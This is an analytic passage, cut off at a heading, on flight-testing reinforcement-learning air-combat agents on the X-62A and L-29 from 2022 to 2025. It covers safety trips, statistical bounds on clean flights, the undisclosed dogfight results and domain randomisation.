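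The documented protections for the agents' flights of December 2022 were the safety trips and the safety pilot. Hobbs and colleagues classify the trips as a switching form of runtime assurance. There is no good public evidence that a filtering monitor was correcting the agents in 2022. Hobbs and colleagues wanted to add a filter that would prevent collisions and keep the jet within its airspace, but their paper concerns a hypothetical test. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes such a filter around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The filter that flew in 2024 supervised a human, and in 2026 the Air Force Test Center was still reporting tests of new safety rules.

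### Twelve flights in December 2022

Between 1 and 16 December 2022, agents from two programmes flew the X-62A on 12 flights from Edwards Air Force Base. Hobbs and colleagues describe an earlier autonomous use of the aircraft, a 2015 project called Have Raider, in which testers tried out a conventional controller for joining up with another aircraft. The 2022 agents differed in that they had learned their behaviour and were flying air combat.

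The first programme, ACE, used agents that DARPA says came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and APL. They dogfought simulated opponents at close range. Each ACE flight included many test points, with simulated weapons and different opponents and starting positions. The second programme was the Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Air Combat Operations (AACO), whose agents fought one-on-one beyond visual range, also against a simulated adversary. Engineers could swap one set of agents for the other in minutes, and on several occasions the two programmes flew within hours of each other.

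Lockheed Martin says agents controlled the jet for more than 17 hours in total. That averages about 85 minutes for each of the 12 flights, which is long for a fighter, because a human pilot also has to take off, fly to the test area and land. The total may include some flying by people, or the jet may have refuelled in the air.

The agents now flew a real jet, with real delays and measurements of its actual motion, but the opponent and the weapons remained computer-generated. An agent could therefore still know exactly where its opponent was, as Falco had in 2020, and a dangerously close pass could not cause a collision. Keeping part of the simulation was sensible because it left engineers with fewer possible causes to investigate if an agent flew badly. But the flights are weak evidence of how the agents would have coped with an opponent they had to find and track.

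Ryan Hefron, who had succeeded Javorsek as ACE's programme manager, said that the teams met no major issues but "did encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results", as one would expect. DARPA's announcement doesn't describe the differences or give their size. AFRL adds that both programmes' agents kept to real airspace boundaries while manoeuvring. Neither announcement gives a win rate, the number of safety trips or a comparison between predicted and actual flight paths. The comparison would have been the most useful of these, because it would have measured how closely real flight matched simulation, and the Edwards test guide calls for checking flights against predictions.

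Shield AI gives one concrete example from its early X-62A flights, though without a date. Pilots found that the agent was too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot, and they suggested that it control its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers built this into the agent's training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety. It doesn't give the rule, but a simple version would make the closing speed proportional to the range r:

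$$\dot r = -k\,r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(t) = r_0\,e^{-kt}.$$

With k at 0.1 per second, the jet would close at 300 feet per second when it was 3,000 feet away and 100 feet per second when it was 1,000 feet away. It would take 11 seconds to close from 3,000 feet to 1,000 feet, and the distance would keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

This may have had more to do with the reward than with the difference between simulation and flight, which Shield AI presents as the lesson. Falco had also charged at its opponents in the simulator, in a contest where close-range hits did the most damage and near misses carried no penalty. An agent that does the same in a real jet has transferred successfully, but it has learned behavior that pilots don't want. A more accurate simulator would not have fixed that, but a pilot reviewing the simulated fights might have caught it before the first flight.

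### Software that changed between flights

AFRL says the AACO team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. *Outgoing director of research at TPS shapes legacy via X-62A VISTA* (Hatch, 2023) gives the fastest turnaround for updated agents as 14 hours.

Shield AI gave larger numbers in a 2024 interview with The Aviationist, *AI Agents in Action*. During one four-week test period, the ACE team changed more than 30,000 lines of flight-critical software and adjusted up to 8 million network parameters per agent. Over three such periods and 21 flights, from December 2022 to September 2023, it changed more than 100,000 lines, or nearly 5,000 per flight.

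An agent's software can be called "flight-critical" because it decides where the jet goes while the agent is engaged. An older Calspan brochure, *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), explains that engineers can change the simulation system quickly, without extensive verification, because it is not critical to the safety of flight. Both descriptions can be true because the automatic monitor and the safety pilot are supposed to save the aircraft if the software fails. Neither changes when the software does. Gray called it "hugely important" that the team had left the safety trips alone.

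Such rapid change makes it almost impossible to build up evidence about any particular agent. If one unchanged agent had flown all 17 hours without a dangerous failure, evaluators could be 95% confident only that its failure rate f satisfied

$$e^{-17f} \ge 0.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad f \le 0.18 \text{ per hour}.$$

That still allows a dangerous failure about every six hours. In fact, at least five agents shared the 17 hours, so they averaged less than three and a half hours each, divided again among whatever versions the developers loaded. Evaluators couldn't have approved the later flights based on the agents' record in the earlier ones, because hardly any agent had a record.

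### Low risk without a proven agent

They approved the flights anyway and classed them as low risk. Gray told The Air Current that every test had this rating, which meant the risk was no greater than "just normally flying an F-16". In *The AI Test Force*, Prince quotes James Valpiani, the school's commandant, as saying that the X-62A can test "very low-maturity software solutions that may perform poorly" without ever really endangering the aircraft or crew.

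The reasoning is easier to see as a product. Leaving aside the ordinary hazards of flying,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{dangerous command}) \times P(\text{protections fail} \mid \text{dangerous command}).$$

In a hypothetical example, agent A does something dangerous on half its flights and agent B on one flight in 100. The trips and the safety pilot together fail to contain the danger once in 100,000 times, so agent A causes harm on one flight in 200,000 and agent B on one in 10 million. If normal F-16 flying carried a risk of one in 50,000 per flight, both agents would count as low risk, although A does something dangerous fifty times as often as B. Even an agent that did something dangerous on every flight would count as low risk, because it would cause harm on only one flight in 100,000.

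Evaluators could approve the 12 flights without proof that any agent was good, because the aircraft limited the harm that a bad agent could do. Their approval is therefore not evidence that any of the learned agents was trustworthy.

The risk then depends entirely on the chance that the protections fail. The X-62A's history is reassuring, because pilots have flown it with deliberately bad controls for three decades. But a learned agent may fail in ways that nobody designing bad controls thought of, and limits that look comprehensive can have gaps. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, found such gaps on the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet that learned agents first flew in July 2023. They assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the safety measures could handle it.

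The XQ-58A's flight computer clipped each of the agent's commands to a permitted range. Bowers and Thomas point out that two permitted commands can be unsafe together, and that the limiter didn't take earlier commands into account, so an agent could move the controls in growing oscillations. The test team also couldn't try out the automatic cut-off without flying the aircraft to the real limits. Bowers and Thomas judged the protections "effective but imperfect". They noted that extra test procedures could cover the gaps but tend to be heavy-handed, and they recommended adding a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres. The X-62A has different protections and a pilot aboard, so it may have none of these gaps. The XQ-58A's gaps are still a good reason to have someone try to defeat a safety system, as the pilot did in September 2024, before relying on it to contain an agent.

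A more basic objection is that flights approved this way don't test combat performance, since an agent that lost every fight would have been just as safe. The protections also make performance harder to test, because they keep agents away from an F-16's limits, where a pilot may win or lose a close fight. A win over a simulated opponent with simulated weapons is only a small advance on the wins of 2020.

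The flights were meant to show engineers how agents behave in a real jet, not to approve an agent for combat. Engineers can learn this only by flying the agents, so requiring proof of good behaviour before the first flight would have made that proof impossible to obtain. Valpiani similarly argues that because people struggle to inspect what a learning algorithm has learned, developers need a more robust safety environment until they can be certain that the algorithms are usable in less controlled ones.

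This is a convincing defence of the December flights, but it applies only to harms that the protections cover. The safety trips that Hobbs and colleagues describe monitor the jet's own state, such as its speed and angle of attack. A jet can be well within all of those limits and still be on a collision course with another aircraft. That didn't matter in December 2022 because the opponent was a computer program. If the opponent had been a crewed F-16, the only documented protection against a collision would have been the safety pilot's judgement.

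## Dogfights against a crewed F-16, 2023–2024

In September 2023, learned agents flying the X-62A began practice dogfights against a real F-16 with a pilot aboard. The dogfights took place over Edwards Air Force Base for about two weeks, and DARPA and the Air Force made them public in April 2024. Officials said that the safety pilots never had to disconnect an agent during the dogfights, but refused to say who won.

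The dogfights ended a campaign of 21 flights that had started in December 2022, according to Defense News. The Air Force's own release, Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), also gives 21 as the total. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts all 21 before the dogfights, which is probably a misunderstanding. None of these accounts gives the number flown against the crewed jet. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic ride* (2024), counts about two dozen similar flights between the first dogfight and May 2024.

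According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024), developers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, changing more than 100,000 lines of code over 21 flights. They loaded new versions from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes after take-off.

### From defence to nose-to-nose passes

Students at the Test Pilot School did much of the test design. The test team began with the agent on the defensive, then let it attack, and finished with the two jets flying at each other. The order probably reflects who controls the distance between the aircraft. The pilot behind decides how close to get, which is the human when the agent is defending and the agent when it is attacking. In a nose-to-nose pass, neither side controls the distance alone, and there is very little time to correct a mistake.

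In the nose-to-nose fights, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, with each flying at roughly 600. (Air & Space Forces Magazine gives "Mach 2", which looks like the closing speed mistaken for the speed of one aircraft.) At that closing speed, 1,760 feet per second, two jets on a collision course at 2,000 feet would collide in 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot could hardly notice a wrong turn, take over and move the aircraft in that time, so the pilot has to judge the pass several seconds earlier, from where the jets are heading.

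James Valpiani, the school's commandant, had good reason to put safety first. He cited dozens of midair collisions in F-16 and F/A-18 units over the last few decades, all between aircraft flown by trained pilots.

### Where the agent got its opponent's position

Ryan Hefron, ACE's programme manager, told The War Zone and other outlets that the team fitted a pod to each jet to form a data link, which sent the crewed F-16's position and motion to the X-62A. The agents therefore didn't have to find the other jet themselves. Cubic Defense (2024), which makes the pods, calls the data "Time Space Position Information". Hefron said ACE had always planned to use a data link because perception was going to be difficult. A nose radar covers only a cone ahead of the jet, and the X-62A had no sensors that could follow an opponent all the way round a turning fight.

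Valpiani described what the aircraft received as "perfect state data", but Hefron said that it contained noise and was less clean than what an agent might get in a simulator. Even so, the agent received a steady supply of measurements from a pod on a cooperating aircraft, which an enemy aircraft won't carry.

The link's delay needn't have mattered much. A jet flying at 600 miles per hour moves 176 feet in a fifth of a second, but if each position report includes the jet's velocity and the time of measurement, software can estimate the jet's current position. Even if the pilot had started a 5 g turn at the moment of measurement, the estimate would be only about three feet off. Software can't compensate as well when an infrared camera or radar loses its target, because the estimate gets worse the longer the target is missing.

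People may have done some of the sensing too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, an Edwards spokesman says that human operators locked onto the targets in the 2024 dogfights while the agent flew. The jet had no radar, so it's unclear what locking on involved, but the account suggests that the agent wasn't choosing its own target.

The fights therefore tested whether an agent's flying transferred to a real jet against an improvising opponent, but left out most of the sensor problem. Valpiani defended this omission as a way to isolate variables. He said that even with such good data the team found many differences from the simulator, but he didn't say how large they were.

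Bad data from the pods could also raise the risk of a collision. The War Zone says the X-62A's safety trips include code to help avoid midair collisions, which earlier descriptions of the trips didn't mention. That code would need the other jet's position, most likely from the same pods that supplied it to the agent. A wrong position could then cause both the agent and the safety trips to fail. The safety pilot could at least look out of the canopy, which didn't depend on the pods.

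### Turning training rules into requirements

The agents of 2020 had never learned the rules pilots must follow in practice combat. Defense News reports that they also hadn't learned the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Developers added structural limits before the real flights, and Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* says the team worked hard to encode safety algorithms.

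The rules are in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022), a manual for aircrew. Some are easy to convert into conditions a computer can check, but others can hardly be converted at all.

| Rule for pilots | Condition for software | Information needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at least 500 feet from the other aircraft | Distance ≥ 500 ft | Both positions |
| Stay at least 5,000 feet above the ground when manoeuvring without limits | Height ≥ 5,000 ft | Height above the terrain |
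| Stop a gun attack from more than 135 degrees off the opponent's tail inside 9,000 feet | No shot when both limits apply | The opponent's position and heading |
| An attacker who loses sight of the opponent turns away from its last known position | Turn away when the track is lost | Whether the track is still good |
| Stop the fight if a dangerous situation is developing | No simple condition | Judgement |

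The gun rule alone would have ruled out Falco's head-on shots, since the simulated gun's whole range in 2020 was inside 9,000 feet.

An agent that always receives its opponent's position over a data link never loses sight of the opponent, so the fourth rule never applies, and a clean record on it is no evidence that the agent would follow the rule. For the fifth rule, the manual lets any crew end a fight by calling "knock it off" on the radio. The pilots aboard the two jets could presumably do that for the agent.

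One way to teach an agent a rule is to subtract something from its reward whenever it breaks the rule in training. This doesn't forbid anything. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a violation of the 500-foot rule costs c. If an attack raises the chance of winning by Δ and has a probability q of breaking the rule, the agent does better by attacking whenever

$$\Delta > c\,q.$$

With Δ at 0.3 and c at 2, the agent will accept up to a 15% chance of passing too close. Raising c to 30 reduces that to 1%, but if c is high enough, the agent may learn to avoid its opponent altogether, which is safe but useless in a dogfight. Training also bases the penalty on distances in the simulator. If the real jet turns slightly wider than the simulated one, an agent that learned to pass at 510 feet will break the rule even though it learned the rule correctly.

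Developers can instead put the rule into separate software that overrides or corrects the agent. Singletary and colleagues tested such software on the X-62A in September 2024, using an airspace boundary as the rule, with a human pilot flying. The pilot first flew straight at the boundary, and the software banked the jet and turned it parallel. The pilot then gave aggressive commands to roll towards the boundary for about 25 seconds, and the software replaced them with much smaller ones that kept the jet on its heading.

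An airspace boundary stays where it is, which makes it a much easier thing to avoid than another aircraft. Take two jets flying directly at each other, with the gap closing at 1,760 feet per second. To pass 500 feet apart they need a sideways acceleration a, relative to each other, for a time t such that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2 = 500 \text{ feet}.$$

If only the agent turns, at 5 g, this takes 2.5 seconds, so it has to start when the jets are about 4,400 feet apart. If both turn at 5 g in opposite directions, 1.8 seconds and 3,100 feet are enough. These figures ignore the time needed to roll into the turn. If the other pilot turns the same way as the agent, a is zero and they still collide. Pilots have a convention to prevent this. Under the manual, two aircraft meeting head-on each move to the right unless that would make their paths cross, and the one with its nose higher tries to go over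 the top. The agent and its monitor both need the same convention, because no turn guarantees separation from a pilot who might do anything.

ACE probably used both methods. Johns Hopkins APL built the software that connects all the programme's agents to the X-62A, and implemented training rules and safety protocols as part of that work. Its engineers also monitored the rules in software before Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's flight in May 2024. It isn't clear whether the software corrected an agent that was about to break a rule or only recorded what happened.

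In DARPA's video, Valpiani said there had been "no violations of the training rules", according to The Debrief's *DARPA's Groundbreaking "ACE" Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*. That is an improvement on the 2020 final, in which both aircraft routinely broke the rules, but the reason is unclear. The agents may have learned the rules, or other software may have prevented violations. The team may also have kept the jets well away from the limit, since the closest reported pass in 2023 was 2,000 feet, four times the minimum in the manual. The human pilot in the other F-16 was trying to keep a safe distance too, and so was partly responsible for every clean pass.

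An evaluator would want to know which of these explanations was right. If the monitor mostly kept the aircraft within limits, it has to go with the agent to the next aircraft. If the agent did, retraining might undo it. Hobbs and colleagues planned to separate the two contributions in a hypothetical formation-flying test by flying the collision-avoidance and boundary software with a scripted controller as well as with the neural network. Testers can script the aircraft to head for a limit as often as they like, and any correction then comes from the monitor. A log of how often the monitor stepped in would be enough to assess the agent's contribution.

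### What 21 clean flights can show

According to Kohler, no safety pilot disconnected an agent during the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports the same for the flights leading up to them. Both accounts refer to pilots taking control, but the X-62A's automatic trips can also disconnect an agent, and neither account mentions how often that happened.

The record is reassuring for a pilot about to serve as safety pilot, because it reflects the whole arrangement of agent, trips, data link, test rules and crew that the pilot will be part of. It is less useful to a pilot who might one day fly beside an agent without that arrangement. An evaluator needs to know how often an agent would need rescuing, and how well the record can answer that depends on the sample size.

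Suppose an agent has the same probability p of needing to be disconnected on every flight, and that flights are independent of each other. The chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p) to the power n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Clean trials in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
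| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For 21 flights the bound is about 13% per flight, which means that 21 clean flights can't rule out a failure rate that high. It isn't an estimate of the agents' actual failure rate. The 21 flights are the total for the campaign and serve here as an illustration, since those before September 2023 had no crewed opponent to endanger. If the dogfights took five flights, the bound for them would be 45%.

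A short run of clean flights is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If one agent needs rescuing on one flight in 1,000 and another on one in 20, the first would complete 21 flights without a rescue 98% of the time and the second 34% of the time. An evaluator who initially thought it equally likely that either agent was flying would, after 21 clean flights, be only about 74% sure that the better one was flying.

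Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flights without a failure. ACE flew 21 times in ten months, and at that pace 3,000 flights would take more than a century. One in 1,000 is only an example target, because Valpiani said that neither civil nor military authorities have a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems.

Counting engagements instead of flights gives more trials, but they may not be independent. If each of the 21 flights had included ten engagements, there would be 210 trials and the bound would fall to 1.4% per engagement. Ten fights on one afternoon share the same software, pods and weather, and often the same opponent. If a flaw in that day's software would show up in all ten or in none, the ten should count as one trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which is partly about self-driving cars,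 covers the case of an assessor who doubts that successive runs of the software are independent. That doubt is at least as reasonable for consecutive dogfights.

The bigger problem, as in December 2022, is that the agents changed between flights. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), also about self-driving cars, assumes a constant failure rate only for a finalised version of the software in unchanging conditions. It assumes that thoroughly retraining a component changes the rate. If developers altered every agent before every flight, each version flew at most once, and the table shows how much evidence one clean flight provides.

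Even if the 21 flights are poor evidence about any one agent, they may still be evidence about the X-62A as a test aircraft. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* allows that a whole vehicle's failure rate might stay roughly constant while its learned parts change, if conventional safety systems keep the overall rate far below that of the learned parts. This fits the X-62A quite well, because the trips and the safety pilot stayed while the agents changed. On this reading, 21 flights with many different agents are more informative than 21 with the same one, because they tested the protections against more kinds of behaviour. The bound is still 13%, but it applies to the aircraft and its protections, which will remain in place on the next flight.

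*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a method for self-driving cars in which well-founded prior confidence in the failure rate reduces the testing needed, perhaps to a feasible level, though it concludes that each software version still needs some testing on the road. For an air combat agent, most of that prior confidence would have to come from simulation, but the flights took place because nobody knew how far to trust the simulation. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the Associated Press that until an aircraft flies "it's all guesswork".

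The strength of the evidence depends on the claim. In a 2026 announcement, DARPA says that the X-62A flights "proved an AI agent could autonomously pilot a fighter jet in a dogfight". One good dogfight is enough to prove that an agent can do this, and ACE had more than one. Hefron's 2024 claim, that the test was meant to show that such agents can be tested safely, is a bit stronger but also has decent support. The 21 flights provide very little evidence about how often a given agent would fail.

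### The withheld win–loss record

Hefron declined to give the results of the dogfights because they were classified, and Valpiani cited national security. Hefron added that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing".

The Air Force has reasons to keep the score secret whether the agents won or lost, because the result would reveal either a capability or a weakness. Its manual for practice combat already tells units to restrict access to training results associated with the tactical capabilities or deficiencies of weapons systems. If officials would have withheld the score either way, their refusal to release it is not evidence of who won.

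The Associated Press reported in May 2024 that some versions of the agents were already beating human pilots. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9% of its engagements. He didn't say where those engagements took place, but the figure must come almost entirely from simulation. A 99.9% record with any losses requires at least 1,000 fights, far more than ACE's 21 flights could have included.

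Hefron has a point about the evaluators' next decision, because the score has little bearing on whether another flight would be safe. An evaluator interested in transfer would still want the score, ideally next to the same agent's score against the same pilot in the simulator. If an agent won 80% of those fights in the simulator and 50% in the air, something failed to transfer. Detecting such a drop would take many fights, because a score of 50% from 20 fights in the air has a margin of error of about 22 points either way.

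Without a published score, squadron pilots can't apply Taylor's test for overtrust, which compares the agent's chance of success with the pilot's own. Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, had insisted that fighter pilots must be completely satisfied that autonomous aircraft are trustworthy and safe to fly with before the Air Force buys thousands of them. The Air Force may have shown pilots classified results without publishing them, but outsiders can't check whether the pilots' trust matches the record.

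### Frank Kendall's flight

On 2 May 2024 Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A for about an hour, with a safety pilot behind him. He pressed a button on the stick to start the agent at the beginning of each engagement. By his own account, in DefenseScoop's *Air Force's Kendall* (2024), there were ten or a dozen different situations and three different agents. The jet pulled 5 g at more than 550 miles per hour and came within 1,000 feet of a crewed F-16, half the closest distance reported for 2023. Hatch and Kozaitis, in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, the official account, write that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the test flight. (They also call the opponent a "simulated threat", which presumably means a friendly aircraft playing the enemy, since the Associated Press had a reporter there and describes a second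 F-16 with a human pilot.)

The opposing pilot had 2,000 to 3,000 hours of experience, and Kendall called the contest "roughly an even fight". He thought the agents would have beaten a less experienced pilot. Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight* (2024) describes one engagement in which the two jets chased each other in a circle, each maneuvering for a missile shot. Kendall's judgement is the closest thing to a public result, but it is a rough one. If the agents had won exactly five of ten fights, their true win rate against that pilot could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. That rate would also be an average over three agents that may have differed a lot.

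After landing, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the still-learning agent to decide whether to launch weapons in war, according to the Associated Press. The AP also reported him saying that there will always be human oversight when weapons are used. The two statements are compatible if a person authorises an attack and the agent picks the moment to fire, though Kendall may have meant something broader. The following week he told a conference that the technology was "not quite ready yet".

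The flight was mainly an endorsement. The Associated Press, which was allowed to watch if it published only afterwards, writes that Kendall went to Edwards partly to "make a public statement of confidence", and FLYING called the ride a new vote of confidence from the Air Force's leadership. After Kendall announced the flight to senators in April, Johns Hopkins APL and the other teams spent the weeks before it running tests to make sure it went well. Its success is weaker evidence than that of an ordinary test flight, because such thorough rehearsal made it less likely to expose a flaw.

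Kendall's flight was some evidence that the agents were safe, since people seldom put themselves at risk in equipment they think is dangerous, and he said he felt "no apprehension" even when the jet began to manoeuvre hard. But he had a safety pilot behind him and the X-62A's built-in protections, so his calm was reasonable whether or not the agents were any good. Twelve engagements without a failure would leave a 95% upper confidence bound of 22% on the failure rate, even if they were all independent and all flown by the same agent.

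Endorsements can still change what pilots believe, as the Auto-GCAS video did. But Kendall's ride had much less testing behind it than that video. A pilot who trusted a learned agent because Kendall had flown with one would be relying on Kendall's confidence in three versions that developers may since have replaced.

His conclusion about weapons went furthest beyond what he had seen. The agents in his flight manoeuvred to reach a firing position, with simulated weapons. In war, deciding whether to launch also requires establishing that the other aircraft is an enemy, that the rules of engagement allow an attack and that nobody else is in the way. Over Edwards there was one other aircraft, everyone knew which side it was on, and it carried a pod that reported its position, so the flight could not have shown an agent getting such a decision wrong.

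The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned of "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software", an objection that applies however well an agent dogfights. Kendall accepted part of it, telling the same conference that people remain responsible for creating, testing and using these machines, and that the United States still has to work out how to hold those people accountable.

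## Experiments on transfer from simulation to flight, 2024–2025

In June 2024, a month after Kendall's flight, Lockheed Martin announced that one of its agents had flown an L-29, the jet trainer used in the University of Iowa's trust experiments. A human had probably moved the controls in those experiments, but this time the agent's commands went to the aircraft. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024), the agent flew eight test cases per flight against a virtual adversary, including head-on fights and fights that began at an angle. In some cases the agent had to support a missile it had fired, and in others it had to defeat one fired at it.

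The agent commanded only heading, speed and altitude, so conventional software did even more of the flying than it does with the X-62A's command path. This makes transfer easier, so success with such commands is weaker evidence that an agent commanding g and roll rate would transfer, and weaker still for an agent that moves the control surfaces itself, as Falco did in 2020.

Lockheed Martin reported "clean sim-to-real transfer", while Thomas Schnell, who runs the Iowa laboratory, said that the complete system did "even better in live flight than in simulation". These statements don't quite fit together, because if the system did better in the air, the simulator was wrong about something. This error was in the agent's favour, but evaluators who don't know its cause can't assume that the next one will be too. Lockheed Martin gave no scores for either setting.

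By November the tests involved three jets. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024) describes a test in which a human battle manager aboard an L-39 used a touchscreen to assign targets to agents flying two L-29s. The agents then worked together against two mock enemy jets with simulated sensors and weapons. This was the third test in a series that began with a jamming mission, in which two piloted L-29s stood in for drones (Lockheed Martin, 2023).

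The battle manager had roughly the job that ACE planned for future fighter pilots, but apparently didn't have to fly as well. Pilots may find it difficult to do both. The War Zone's report on these flights quotes Michael Atwood of the drone maker General Atomics, who had tried using a tablet in a jet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane" at the same time. Lockheed Martin published no measure of the battle manager's workload or trust.

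The L-29s gave the company a cheaper stage between the simulator and a fighter, much like the one DARPA had skipped in ACE. With pilots aboard, they also avoided US aviation rules that, according to The War Zone, severely restrict uncrewed flights and often make a piloted jet the quickest way to test software meant for a drone.

### Have Remy

In 2025 Lockheed Martin's agents moved to the X-62A in a project called Have Remy. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with the company on agents that could evade missiles.

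Aerospace America gives the fullest account, based on interviews with two Air Force participants, the fighter pilot Young Wu and the flight test engineer James Wang. Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified, randomised missile scenarios. The best moved from a low-fidelity simulator to a medium-fidelity one and then a high-fidelity one. In the high-fidelity simulator, students sat in a simulated cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air.

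This promotion system tests transfer between simulators before the transfer to real flight. An agent that wins by exploiting an error in the simplest simulator will probably do worse in the next one, unless both contain the same error. The drop in score at each promotion therefore measures how fragile the agent is, and it takes no extra work to record. It can't expose an error common to all three simulators, though. Choosing the best few of several dozen agents makes such errors more dangerous, because an agent that exploits one will score higher and is more likely to be selected.

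At least five agents flew the X-62A, in about six flights over Edwards in the autumn of 2025. The crew took off manually, with the agents on a tablet connected to the aircraft, then chose a scenario and an agent and pressed "go". The agent then flew against a simulated missile. The run ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit by it or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over and either set up another run or landed.

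Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points in total, or about 17 per flight, and about 20 per agent if the agents flew equally often. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, which covers a briefing by OJ Sanchez, the head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division, adds that the agents pulled just under 6 g and stayed above a minimum speed without any pilot having to intervene. The 6 g limit, which the article attributes to the aircraft, was presumably specific to these tests, since an F-16 can pull 9 g. An agent evading a real missile would have reason to pull more than 6 g, and these flights couldn't show how it would behave there.

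Using a simulated missile also limited what the flights could test. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* reports that the onboard AI detected the missile, but with no real missile in the air, any warning had to come from the simulation. In combat, a pilot might get a late warning, a false one or none at all. The Aviationist lists flares, chaff (metal strips that confuse radar) and electronic jamming as defences pilots use besides manoeuvres, but the accounts of Have Remy mention none of them.

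### Training on a range of simulators

The project relied on domain randomisation. In ordinary training, the simulator has one fixed set of properties, such as the jet's weight, its drag and the delay before it responds to a command. With domain randomisation, it draws new values from a chosen range for each run. Write ξ for one such set of values and p(ξ) for the distribution that the developers chose. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward over all the draws:

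$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\,\Big|\,\xi\Big]\Big].$$

The real jet's values, ξ_real, do not appear in this formula. The method works only if an agent that does well on average over p(ξ) also does well at ξ_real.

*VisFly* (2024), which presents a simulator for camera-guided drones, treats randomisation as an alternative to making the simulator more realistic. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Maneuver Control of a Variable-Pitch MAV* (2025) applies randomisation to a small drone. Its simulator varies the sensor noise and the estimated properties of the aircraft, and widens the variation as training gets harder, so that the network can learn basic control first. James Wang gave Aerospace America a similar explanation of Have Remy, saying the hope is that the real aircraft's behaviour will fall somewhere among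 the variations used in the agent's training.

A simple example with control delay shows what the method gains and what it costs. Suppose an agent corrects an error e in the jet's bank angle by rolling at a rate proportional to the error, but every command takes effect τ seconds late:

$$\dot e(t) = -k\,e(t-\tau).$$

The agent has only one thing to learn, the strength of its correction, k. If k is too low, the error lingers. If k is too high, the agent is still correcting an error that has already gone, and the jet swings past the target. Let training penalise the squared error, added up over time. For a sudden error of size 1, the total penalty is

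$$C(k,\tau) = \frac{1+\sin k\tau}{2k\cos k\tau} \qquad \text{for } k\tau < \frac{\pi}{2},$$

and above that limit the swings grow for ever. An agent that trains only with a delay of 0.1 seconds does best with k at about 7.4. One that trains on delays of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds, in equal shares, does best with k at about 3.

| Real delay (seconds) | Penalty, trained on 0.1 only | Penalty, trained on 0.1 to 0.3 |
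| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 1.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | swings grow | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | swings grow | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | swings grow | 4.7 |
| 0.6 | swings grow | swings grow |

If the real delay is 0.1 seconds, randomisation makes the agent about 50% worse, but the agent can handle any delay in its training range and copes passably at 0.4 seconds, which is outside it. At 0.6 seconds the agent is useless, and more training on the same range would not help. Developers who had measured the real delay could train the agent for that delay.

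A neural network can do better than a single number k. Given its recent commands and the jet's responses, it can estimate the delay and adjust, which may be what James Wang meant when he said that the agents "must learn to adapt". But it learns this from the delays in its training, so an unfamiliar delay is still a risk.

Real aircraft also have many properties that could be out of range. If ten properties each have an independent 95% chance of being within range, the chance that all ten are is about 60%. Developers may also overlook a property. Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, varied a small drone's simulated properties by up to 30%. Their network had trained on measurements that arrived 40 to 50 times a second, but in early flights the drone's software supplied them only 10 to 20 times a second. Varying the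 aircraft's properties doesn't prepare a network for slower measurements, and matching the two rates was one of the keys to successful transfer.

The same drone is an example of reality lying well outside the range without causing trouble. After the flights, van Hamersveld and colleagues found a bug that had made turning about twice as hard in training as it should have been, yet the network had still intercepted targets in the air. The results in the table suggest why. The agent trained on delays up to 0.3 seconds has no difficulty with a shorter delay but fails with a much longer one. An error that makes the simulated aircraft harder to fly than the real one reduces performance somewhat, while the opposite error can cause a loss of control.

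### The turn that lifted the crew out of their seats

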